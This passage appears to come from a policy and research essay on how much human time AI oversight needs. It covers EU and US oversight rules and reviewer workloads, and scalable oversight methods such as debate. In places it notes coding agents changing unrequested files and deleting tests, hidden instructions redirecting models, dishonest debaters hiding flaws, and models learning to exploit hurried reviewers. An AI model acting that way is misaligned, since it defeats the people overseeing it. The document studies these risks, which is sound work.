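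EU law also limits how difficult a platform can make it to complain. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Meta avoided a possible fine by promising to simplify how people report content on Facebook and Instagram, a process the European Commission had found too complicated. Meta's promises also cover the system for challenging its decisions, which must be "easily accessible", according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If more people then complain, Meta will need more reviewers or have to spend less time on each complaint.

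## What laws and company rules add to reviewers' work

EU law requires Meta to make it easy to complain, but it doesn't set how many people must answer the complaints or how long they should spend on each. Most rules on human oversight of AI have the same gap. They specify who must check, record or be able to stop something, but the employer decides how much time that person gets.

### The EU's AI Act

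The AI Act's main provision on human oversight requires less checking than people often assume. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and medicine, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, context and autonomy.

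Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Suppose a bank's system refuses 1,000 loan applications a week. The bank might comply by having staff approve every refusal, or by having someone watch for unusual patterns and examine a sample of 50. Staff would review 20 times as many refusals under the first arrangement, so their workload depends mostly on which one the bank chooses.

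A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching faces in camera footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to work for different organisations and allows one of them to be the person operating the system. "Separately" could mean that the second person must not see the first one's answer, but Article 14 doesn't specify this. In the children's hospital described earlier, nurses completed nearly all their required double checks, but almost none were independent.

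The two-person rule also has a large exception. It doesn't apply to police, border, migration or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and these authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it. "Support" might include enough time for the work, but Article 26 doesn't define the term and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

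None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030.

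The amendment also softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that people who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26's stricter wording on competence still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Data protection, platforms and health insurance

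Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene.

An organisation can therefore involve a person in every decision, or automate the decisions and have a person review them on request. For the bank, the first option means 1,000 reviews a week. If 3% of refused applicants ask for a review, the second means 30, and mistakes are probably more common among those 30 than among all 1,000. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities sets no minimum time for a review, but it says that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with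 the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Digital Services Act gives reviewers more items to handle by letting users complain about moderation decisions, and it requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions on those complaints. A platform that removes or restricts a post must also give its author a statement of reasons, while a platform that leaves a reported post up only has to send the person who reported it a short notice. Software can write much of the statement, but if a moderator has to supply any of it, removing a post takes longer than leaving it up, which matters to moderators who have a quota.

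California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI refuse care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical question, may refuse, delay or reduce treatment on that ground, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers can still approve requests automatically, so the law adds reviews only where a mistake would deny someone care. Insurers must periodically review how well the software performs, but the law doesn't require them to measure how many of its errors the physicians catch.

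Reviewers can do almost no review under a requirement like California's if it sets no minimum time. When ProPublica reported on the insurer Cigna in 2023, many states already expected a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds. Cigna's software picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 of these claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the process helped it pay doctors faster for routine tests.

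### Rules for AI-written code

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, which binds only those who adopt it. Under it, a developer must approve all AI-generated code before it goes into a program, and the approval means they have reviewed and understood the code. They should read each changed file instead of relying on the agent's summary. Files that can do particular damage, such as deployment scripts, need named reviewers. The team should record who approved each change and which tool and model version produced it. Comments from an AI reviewer don't replace any of these steps.

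OWASP warns that coding agents often change files nobody asked them to touch, and that reviewers thinking about the requested change overlook the others. It calls this the most common review failure in work with coding agents but gives no figures. It recommends reading every file and using automatic checks that flag unexpected changes or deleted tests, which direct reviewers to what they are most likely to miss.

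Newman and colleagues say that OWASP and Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used operating system, both require human review of every pull request, but Debian's own text is milder. In August 2026 its developers voted on eight proposals about generative AI, ranging from a ban to conditional acceptance. Under the winning proposal, recorded in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output before they submit it. The proposal does not add a second reviewer or require anyone to disclose AI use.

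In Debian's vote, supporters of an LLM ban argued that newcomers who submit AI output strain reviewers unnecessarily and may burn them out. Another losing proposal included the objection that the extra work often falls on people other than those who used the AI. The winning text assigns the first check to contributors but can't ensure that they do it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that reviewers have the same information as before, the changed code itself.

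Guidance from Defra, the British environment ministry, calls for human approval before an AI model's output is used to write to a database, run a command or merge code, and for a second reviewer on security-critical code. If applied literally to a coding agent, the approval requirement would bring back the frequent permission prompts that Anthropic has largely replaced with an automated check. Defra's reason for the requirement is that hidden instructions in the material a model reads can redirect the model, and no technical fix fully prevents this.

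### What the rules add and what they leave out

The table sorts the main duties by what they add to oversight.

| Rule | Items | Steps | Reviewers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Depends on the deployer | – | Two for each remote biometric match | Means to interpret, override and stop |
| AI Act, Article 26 | – | Monitoring, incident reports | – | Competence, training, authority, support |
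| GDPR, Article 22 | Serious decisions, or requests for review | – | – | Authority and competence, in guidance |
| Digital Services Act | User complaints | Reasons for restrictions | – | Qualified staff |
| California | Refusals on medical grounds | Study of the patient's history | – | Licensed clinicians |
| OWASP | All AI-written code | Reading file by file, approval records | Named people for sensitive files | Automatic flags |
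| Debian | – | Review and testing by the contributor | – | – |

The last column mostly covers who the reviewer is and what they can do, rather than how many reviewers there are or how much time they have. Competence matters, since programmers who knew the language better found more of the faults planted in an agent's code. But a rule that requires a trained reviewer without limiting the workload lets an employer give that person 1,500 items a day.

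Article 14 is unusual in mentioning automation bias. It requires suppliers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. Awareness is a modest safeguard, though, because urging people to pay attention had no effect in the early vigilance experiments.

None of the rules in the table limits the number of items per reviewer or requires an organisation to measure the share of faults its reviewers catch. Debian comes closest to limiting load. Under its resolution, anyone planning mass bug reports or large automated changes is expected to seek agreement first, which gives the people who would have to deal with them a chance to object.

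Lawmakers have limited review load elsewhere. In American laboratories, a person who screens cervical smears for signs of cancer may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That leaves an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The law also requires a second look at a sample of the slides judged normal and an annual test on slides with known answers. These rules both limit workload and measure how well screeners detect problems. Screening is much like reviewing AI output, since people search many normal items for a few dangerous ones.

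A regulator could ask for similar evidence under the AI Act, whose Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. Two banks could both pass this checklist even if one catches 90% of wrongful refusals and the other catches 20%.

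Planting known errors would distinguish the two banks, but detecting smaller differences requires large tests. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The expense of large tests may lead regulators to prefer checklists. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and could use them to say when a checklist is not enough.

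### Sixty cases in six hours

Suppose a reviewer at the bank has 360 minutes a day for 60 loan decisions, or six minutes each. Two new rules then require the reviewer to write a reason for every decision and to record which parts of the AI's output they relied on. Each task adds a minute per decision. A full review now takes eight minutes, so the day's 60 decisions take 480 minutes.

| Response | Cases reviewed | Judgement time per case | Reviewer time per day |
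|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new duties | 60 | 6 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Review fewer cases | 45 | 6 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Judge each case faster | 60 | 4 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Add staff | 60 | 6 minutes | 480 minutes |

Keeping both the number of cases and the judgement time unchanged requires a third more reviewer hours. Naito finds that provisions such as Article 14 assume reviewers will have the capacity to examine whatever they approve.

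If the bank adds no staff, the better choice depends on what happens to the other 15 cases. Suppose a reviewer who spends six minutes on a case finds 90% of the errors. On Lijo's search curve, a reviewer who spends four minutes then finds about 78%. If the 15 remaining decisions take effect without review, spending six minutes on each of 45 cases catches only about 68% of all errors, so it is better to spend four minutes on each of the 60. If every decision must be reviewed before it takes effect, six-minute reviews still catch 90%, but the queue grows by 15 cases a day and reaches a full day's work after three days.

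Having to write a reason may make the reviewer notice that they don't have one, so part of the writing time may be spent judging the case. The bank could also have its software record what the reviewer opened, which would remove one of the two minutes and let the reviewer complete 51 cases a day at full depth.

If reviewers had to give reasons only when they overruled the AI, agreeing with it would be quicker. California's law instead makes refusing care take more work than approving it, because only a refusal requires a physician. Lawmakers who can't make both decisions take equal work can at least require more work for the one that does more harm when it's wrong.

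### Whether a weak check is better than none

The legal scholar Ben Green makes the best-known case against oversight mandates in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found that they commonly restrict fully automated decisions, stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, or demand that human involvement be meaningful. All three approaches depend on people being able to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and Green argues from earlier experiments that they mostly can't. Green therefore believes the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes flawed systems easier to adopt and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors.

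This could leave people worse off. Suppose an agency's officials decide 10,000 benefit claims a year by hand and get 3% wrong, which is 300 mistakes. The agency would reject an algorithm that gets 5% wrong if no one checked its decisions, but adopts it because officials will review every one. If they catch 30% of the algorithm's 500 errors, 350 remain. The review removes 150 errors, but the requirement has led to 50 more mistakes than before. The officials would have to catch more than 40% of the errors for the change to reduce mistakes.

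The argument depends on the agency adopting a system it would otherwise have rejected. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, the review prevents 150 mistakes, and Green's objection is much weaker. Agencies seldom record what they would have done under a different rule, so this part of the argument is hard to test.

Defenders of mandates can reply that catching individual errors is only one purpose of a mandate. The GDPR lets a refused applicant contest a bank's decision before a person who can change it, and that right is valuable even if the bank's own reviewers catch few errors. A named overseer and logs also help to establish what went wrong. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that if an AI system causes harm and someone questions whether the organisation complied, it will matter how closely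 overseers followed their instructions.

The power to stop a system can also be useful when detection is poor. Anthropic's testers refused about 14% of dangerous commands. If reviewers have a 14% chance of noticing a fault each time it occurs, they have about a 95% chance of noticing it at least once in 20 occurrences, and once is enough if they can then halt the system. This works only for faults that recur and that reviewers can recognise, and the first harmful decisions will already have taken effect.

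A mandate secures accountability only if the person responsible also has the power to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Article 26 addresses this by requiring that overseers have authority, but an official who can reject any decision but has only six seconds to consider it is in much the same position.

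Green proposes that before the public reviews an agency's plan to use an algorithm, the agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. This would meet the objection about adoption while keeping the right to contest a decision and the power to stop a system. Regulators could accept a reviewer's signature as establishing who is responsible, but an agency that wants credit for reducing errors through human review would have to show how many errors reviewers catch.

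### Whether the duties fall on the same people

The legal texts give mixed support to the assumption, common among critics of new requirements, that they all add work for the same reviewers. Some duties arise once per system, such as registering it, keeping its logs or assessing its effects on fundamental rights. A compliance department can usually handle these without taking time from reviewers. Other duties arise with every case and can reduce the time a reviewer has to judge it, for example from six minutes to four.

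In police work, the duties that arise with each case can accumulate. Under Article 26, officers who use AI to search recorded footage for a particular suspect must generally get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They must document each use in the police file, and no decision that harms someone legally may be based on the system's output alone. Two people must also verify the match, unless national law waives this requirement. A large force could divide these tasks, but in a small one the investigator may do most of them.

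Gaube and colleagues think effective oversight often has to be spread over several people. An operator watches individual outputs, a specialist reviews borderline cases, developers track the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer checks that the operators and developers communicate. An organisation with that many staff can add duties without adding much to any one person's workload. Some organisations seem not to have decided who does what. A practitioner writing for IAPP reports, from experience rather than a survey, that teams asked to document human oversight point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Such a chart would not show whether the named overseer already has a full day's work.

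EU lawmakers have tried to reduce duplication, mainly for organisations. The 2026 amendment lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment instead of repeating it. Banks can satisfy the AI Act's monitoring duty by following existing financial rules. In the amendment's preamble, lawmakers acknowledge that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, which they attribute to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The preamble doesn't cover the hours of the people who carry out oversight.

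When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that human oversight would cost an organisation using a high-risk system about €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use. At €40 an hour and 220 working days a year, that pays for 34 to 55 minutes of oversight a day, enough to review six to nine of the bank's 60 daily cases at six minutes each. Reviewing all 60 would cost about €53,000 a year. The estimate makes sense if organisations mostly monitor patterns and examine samples, but it is far too low for a busy system in which a person reviews every decision.

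In Newman and colleagues' survey at Microsoft, the median respondent reviewed code for six to ten hours a week, and 62% said they had found it difficult to keep up over the past six weeks, while 18% disagreed. The researchers didn't ask which reviews a law or company rule required, so the results don't show how much of the load comes from requirements rather than from more code.

Because Articles 14 and 26 don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, nobody can yet compare reviewers' workloads before and after the rules take effect. Organisations can use the delay to record a baseline of how many cases each reviewer handles, how long each case takes and how much of that time goes on documentation. They would then need to record the same figures after the rules apply. If the same reviewers were also given cases with a fixed number of planted errors each time, the comparison would show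 whether the new duties had reduced the number they catch.

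## What scalable oversight proposals assume about human time

The rules on human oversight mostly assume that reviewers will find the time. Some AI safety researchers instead expect AI systems to produce far more work than people can check, and look for ways to oversee it with a small amount of human judgement. These methods, known as scalable oversight, often use AI assistance to judge work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to judge unaided. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the high cost of frequent human evaluation as one reason for scalable oversight.

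Scalable oversight methods still need people, so a requirement that fills reviewers' days could also take time away from these methods, depending on where each one uses a person and who that person is.

### Where each method uses a person

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Suppose a company wants to know whether a 5,000-line code change is safe. One AI system argues that it is, and another argues that it isn't. They answer each other until the disagreement narrows to a small question, such as whether line 412 sends a password to an outside server. A person then decides who won and may never read the other 4,999 lines. The company trains both systems to win such debates.

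Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, begins with a task that people can judge unaided. They choose the better of two outputs, such as two short code changes. Developers train a second AI model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and train the coding system to produce work that the reward model scores highly. The reward model can score millions of outputs, so people judge only a sample. To judge a harder task, such as writing a whole program, people get help from the systems trained in the previous round. One system might summarise the program's parts while another tests them. Developers use these assisted judgements to train the next reward model, then repeat the process with harder tasks.

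In a simpler method, an AI system critiques an output, and a person reads the critique before judging the output. The person doesn't have to search for faults but still has to check whether each criticism is right. If the AI raises five problems with every code change and each takes two minutes to check, the reviewer needs ten minutes per change, even when all five are false alarms.

| Method | What the person judges | How often | What the person must get right |
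|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Which AI system won the argument | Once per judged debate, during training | The point on which the debate turns |
| Recursive reward modelling | Which of two outputs is better | For a sample of outputs at each level of difficulty | Comparisons at every level, since each level supports the next |
| AI-written critiques | Whether the criticism is valid and the output acceptable | For each output that gets a human verdict | The difference between a real fault and a plausible false one |

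Debate and recursive reward modelling assume that one person can judge each smaller task clearly and correctly, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They expect experts to keep disagreeing about some of the smaller tasks, although splitting up a task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole.

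A person's accuracy also depends on their working conditions. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, expertise and incentives affect how accurately people report even their own values. Someone who judges 200 debates a day may start to side with whichever system sounds more confident.

### A budget for each action

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that discussions of scalable oversight should focus on AI systems that take many actions, each of which a person could eventually understand, but only by spending more time than is available. He thinks this case is more central than the one often discussed, a system whose actions nobody could ever understand. An organisation has to decide how much human time to spend on each action, and that amount determines how subtle a problem it can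 catch.

A reader's question under the essay led to the example of an AI agent that adds a feature to a program, tests it and submits a pull request. To judge whether the change contains a security hole, the reviewer may need to understand parts of the existing program, the purpose of the change and the agent's tests. They can also read the full record of what the agent did. A competent programmer can do all of this, but it takes a long time.

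Suppose agents submit 10,000 such changes a week to a company whose 20 reviewers each have 30 hours a week for review, or 3.6 minutes per change. If a well-hidden security hole takes two hours to find on average, a reviewer who follows Lijo's search curve has a 3% chance of finding it in that time. An AI tool that cut the average search to 12 minutes would raise the chance to 26%. Without the tool, the company would need 200 reviewers to get the same result. Shlegeris sees the point of scalable oversight as getting better oversight from the same amount of human time.

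The company could also spend its 600 hours on 300 changes, at two hours each. Shlegeris suggests that this might be the best strategy for training if large models learn efficiently from few examples, and calls for research on the trade-off between the number and quality of labels, meaning the verdicts, such as scores, that the oversight process produces. But a model can learn from 300 careful labels without anyone reviewing the other 9,700 changes, and the reviewers' work won't stop a security hole in one of those. A company that wants to catch dangerous actions before they take effect therefore has less freedom to concentrate its reviewers' time than one that wants to train a model.

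Shlegeris also distinguishes throughput, the number of judgements a team can make within its budget, from latency, the delay before a judgement arrives. A team that works only office hours might keep up with its weekly load, but an agent that asks for approval at six on Friday evening would still wait 63 hours for an answer. Hiring more people for the same shift raises throughput but doesn't shorten that wait. Delays also cause trouble in training, because the model may have changed by the time a judgement arrives.

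Delay matters most when a person must approve an action before it happens. If a rule instead requires an audit of a sample afterwards, a team can do the same number of checks without keeping any agent waiting. Delay may also affect the quality of review, since a reviewer with a queue of idle agents has a reason to approve quickly.

Shlegeris states a limit to the argument. If an action is subtle enough, even an AI project's whole budget wouldn't pay for an adequate check, so it no longer matters whether reviewers lack time or ability. Shlegeris is mainly concerned with early, very powerful systems that aren't much smarter than people.

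### How few judgements a debate can need

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies how much human judgement a debate needs as the work under review gets longer. One of its examples is a contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Experts can't read a whole contract every time a model in training produces one.

In one of their protocols, system A writes out every step of its work. System B flags a step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step, consulting a person if the step requires human judgement. The number of human judgements stays the same whether A's work has a hundred steps or a million. In a comment under Shlegeris's essay, one of the protocol's authors described this as "the purest quantitative situation for debate".

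The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. Suppose A is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its poor methods. A must state how likely a person is to agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If B objects, human raters judge the study. A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

The number of human judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to those judgements. If the probability that people say yes shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. For a given K, the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work.

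A fixed number can still be large. With K = 1, the paper's formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed study, because the estimate must be precise to a fraction of a percentage point. These constants serve a mathematical proof, and a practical version would use far fewer raters. But a company can't use the theorem to work out how many raters to hire, because it describes only how the need for human judgement grows.

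The theorem also relies on strong assumptions. It represents human judgement as an oracle, a source that answers any question put to it. Where answers vary, each is an independent draw with the same odds, so the thousandth question gets as good an answer as the first. This leaves out fatigue, habituation and any decision to skim. The AI systems must also predict human judgements very accurately, and A must write out reasoning that people could check in full if they had the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible but leave open whether their results hold when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

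*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits (0s or 1s) of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation made of s simple logical operations, the judge needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 23 for a million operations and 33 for a billion. Three of those bits give the two inputs and claimed result of the operation where the mistake is alleged, and the rest identify which operation it is.

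The paper concludes that effective oversight of complex tasks may need very little human judgement, but it assumes a judge that never misreads a bit. A person checking a disputed clause in a contract has to understand it, and the number of bits they read is a poor guide to how long that takes or how often they get it wrong.

A single check decides the debate, so if people misjudge the disputed step 10% of the time, the wrong side wins 10% of such debates, however long the work was. Training can tolerate some random mistakes, because honest arguments still win more often than dishonest ones. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, because if people regularly misjudge one kind of step, a system trained to win can learn to steer debates towards it. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about AI-written research, where training for human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those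 that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Debate also depends on B finding the mistake. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies protocols with one AI system instead of two, describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. The judge would still finish quickly in that case, but only because nobody had pointed out the step that needed checking.

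### Limits that more time may not remove

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a 2026 paper from AISI, argue that human judgement is critical at every stage of making AI systems behave as people want. People choose training data, express preferences between outputs, audit systems and oversee them at work. The paper names five bottlenecks in this supervision:

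- People's judgements are biased and change with context.
- People hold different values and dispute them.
- Attention and throughput are limited.
- People have limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise.
- People without enough expertise can't verify an answer.

Only the third is directly a shortage of time. Longer reviews might reduce some biases too, but a reviewer who doesn't know contract law may read a wrong answer for an hour and still find it convincing. Shlegeris's argument applies best where the reviewer has the necessary expertise or can acquire it. Voudouris and colleagues say researchers have done remarkably little work on the cognitive and social side of these judgements.

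In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) argues mathematically that collecting more feedback may not be enough. Cao models a person as a channel with a limited capacity to convey what they want. Suppose an AI system has to work out which of 1,024 equally likely things a person wants, which takes 10 bits of information, but the person's feedback conveys only 4. By Cao's bound, the system will be wrong at least half the time, since 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 50%. More training examples don't lower that minimum if the feedback is equally uninformative. If the person took longer or answered better questions, and so conveyed 8 bits, the minimum would fall to 10%. The bound therefore supports spending more effort on each judgement, but a company would first have to measure how much information its reviewers convey in a given time.

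AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda leaves open whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth the fewer labels they would produce. It adds that people should ideally decide quickly on both very hard and very easy choices, presumably because extra time helps little with either. The agenda also covers people who audit AI agents for sabotage. They may see a stream of almost entirely harmless actions in code they don't know. Searchers tend to miss rare targets, and these auditors would also lack expertise.

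### What people did with seven minutes and with twenty

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple forms of assistance on human judges and recorded how long the judges took. The judges answered difficult two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could use an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

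In the first experiment, participants questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a chat. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers, which amounts to a very short debate. In the second, participants read an answer by GPT-4 and then researched the question online. Half also got a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
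|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 online workers | 106 freelancers |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48, over several weeks |
| Time per question | About 7 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of people without the extra help | 69% | 74% |
| Accuracy of people with the extra help | 73% | 73% |

Neither kind of help produced a statistically significant overall advantage. Participants in the first experiment did better with the AI than the roughly 55% they had managed alone, but overall they did worse than if they had always accepted its answer. They corrected 72 of its 192 wrong answers (37.5%), and their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right ones.

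The short debate did help in one respect. When the AI was wrong, people who had read arguments for both sides were right more often than those who hadn't. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and the checklist in the second experiment didn't have the same benefit. Many of the successful participants had caught the AI contradicting itself, while in 20 of the 72 cases the AI had switched to the right answer during the chat. A more consistent or more deceptive AI might do either less often.

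In the second experiment, each participant was asked to do about 16 hours of research in total, so haste is a less likely explanation. Yet participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second group, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms three minor claims in the AI's answer may trust its conclusion more, even if the mistake is in a fourth claim they haven't checked.

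Separating this bias from the difficulty of the questions would require a large group who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers, but only ten people did so. On average they did as well as the people with AI help, getting 73% right, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer first may pull good and bad researchers towards the AI's own level, but ten people are too few to establish this.

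The checklist may have failed because it was poor. Experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to help a non-expert. Among the first 67 participants, those with the checklist did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%), perhaps because using it left less time for their own ideas. The difference disappeared among the later 39, who had the bonus and could research for longer, though few did.

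Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people with an AI system outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the AI's answer when they didn't. This strategy takes almost no time and works well, but it adds nothing once the AI knows everything its reviewers know. Accuracy may also have been lower in longer conversations because people talked longer about harder questions.

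In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly", because they tested only simple methods in particular settings. No one in either experiment judged a full debate in which two systems answer each other, and both AI models are now old. The results do show that a method's designers can't assume that a person will judge accurately just because they have paid for 20 minutes of that person's time. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review of hospital questions is right 90% of the time, whereas people in Recchia and colleagues' study were right 74% of the time, though on different questions.

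### Pace and accuracy

Two 2026 studies of AI models also recorded how fast people made their judgments, but neither can show how speed affected accuracy. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six scales. The researchers logged the time per pair to check for fatigue, found that each person's pace stayed steady, and took this as a sign of reliable work.

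Annotators can still skim while keeping a steady pace. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading two such stories takes around 250 seconds, not counting the time to rate them. The fastest annotator probably skimmed from the start, which a check for later rushing wouldn't detect.

In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), one person labelled about 150 items on the work of coding agents in 67 minutes, or about 27 seconds each. Some items required comparing an agent's conclusion with the full record of its actions, which the paper describes as difficult in limited time. On these items, AI judges agreed with each other more than with the person. The judges may have shared a mistake, or the person may have needed more time. The difference matters because researchers often use human labels to decide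 whether AI judges are reliable.

Data from Recchia and colleagues' second experiment could be more useful. Its 48 questions had known answers and came in random order over several weeks, so the data could help show whether accuracy declined as people answered more questions.

### Whether mandates use the same hours

A mandate can take human time away from a scalable oversight method only if both rely on the same people, or if an employer funds one by cutting the other. For debate and recursive reward modelling, neither is likely at most organisations that use AI. These methods need people mainly during training, when developers can hire raters, much as Recchia and colleagues hired freelancers. Duties such as those in the AI Act fall largely on organisations that use the finished system, so requiring a bank's reviewer to spend two more minutes documenting each loan decision would not reduce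 the time raters have at an AI company.

The 2023 debate protocol doesn't use human judges after training. The two systems still debate, but the user accepts one system's output unless the other objects. Since no human judges the debates at that stage, a mandate can't reduce the time spent reviewing them. For the same reason, a company couldn't use this protocol alone to satisfy a law that requires a person to make the decision.

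Added requirements are more likely to affect reviews that use AI-written critiques, because companies can use these critiques in everyday review. In the earlier example, 20 reviewers with an AI tool had 3.6 minutes per code change and a 26% chance of finding a hidden security hole. If a new rule makes them spend one of those minutes keeping records, the chance falls to about 19%.

Many organisations already depend on human reviewers' time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. These figures don't separate checks that a rule requires from checks that the organisation would do anyway.

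Inside AI companies, there are better reasons to expect the same people to do both jobs. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automated safety research in which human researchers both direct the work and assemble the evidence on whether the next model is safe. Their example of such evidence is a survey of Anthropic's research staff in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. Shlegeris expects researchers to be able to produce a few difficult labels themselves, though this would take them a lot of time. AISI points out that some audits involve information too sensitive for the auditors to see, and a company that therefore uses only trusted staff has fewer people to choose from.

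These sources describe what researchers do or may do, but not how they divide their week. They make an overlap plausible but don't show how large it is. A company could find out by logging the hours each expert spends on labelling, release reviews and regulators' questions, and noting which tasks got less time when another took more.

Where the same experts both label outputs and answer regulators, even a modest duty could matter. Suppose five experts together spend 60 hours a week on labels that take two hours each, which gives 30 labels. If a regulator's questions take up 20 of those hours, the experts produce only 20 labels. That loss would hardly affect a company that relies on thousands of quick labels from contractors, but a company that follows Shlegeris's suggestion of fewer, more expensive labels would lose a third of its supply. It also couldn't quickly replace the experts, since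 new staff would need both the knowledge and the access.

Companies as well as regulators could fill these experts' time. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce more research, and to produce it faster, putting reviewers under pressure to get through it quickly. A company that doubles the number of research agents without adding reviewers could use up more expert time than a new reporting duty would.

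When an expert examines a model before release and records which outputs were faulty, developers can also use those judgments as training labels, so the same hour of review can serve both evaluation and training. The labels help only if the expert had enough time to judge well, because a model trained on hurried approvals learns to produce whatever a hurried reviewer will approve.

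## Designing oversight around limited attention

An organisation that can't add reviewer hours can still choose what its reviewers look at. It can, for example, route actions by risk, so that software lets routine actions proceed and people see only a few of the rest. Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that replaced most permission prompts, works this way. New terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

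### Routing actions by risk

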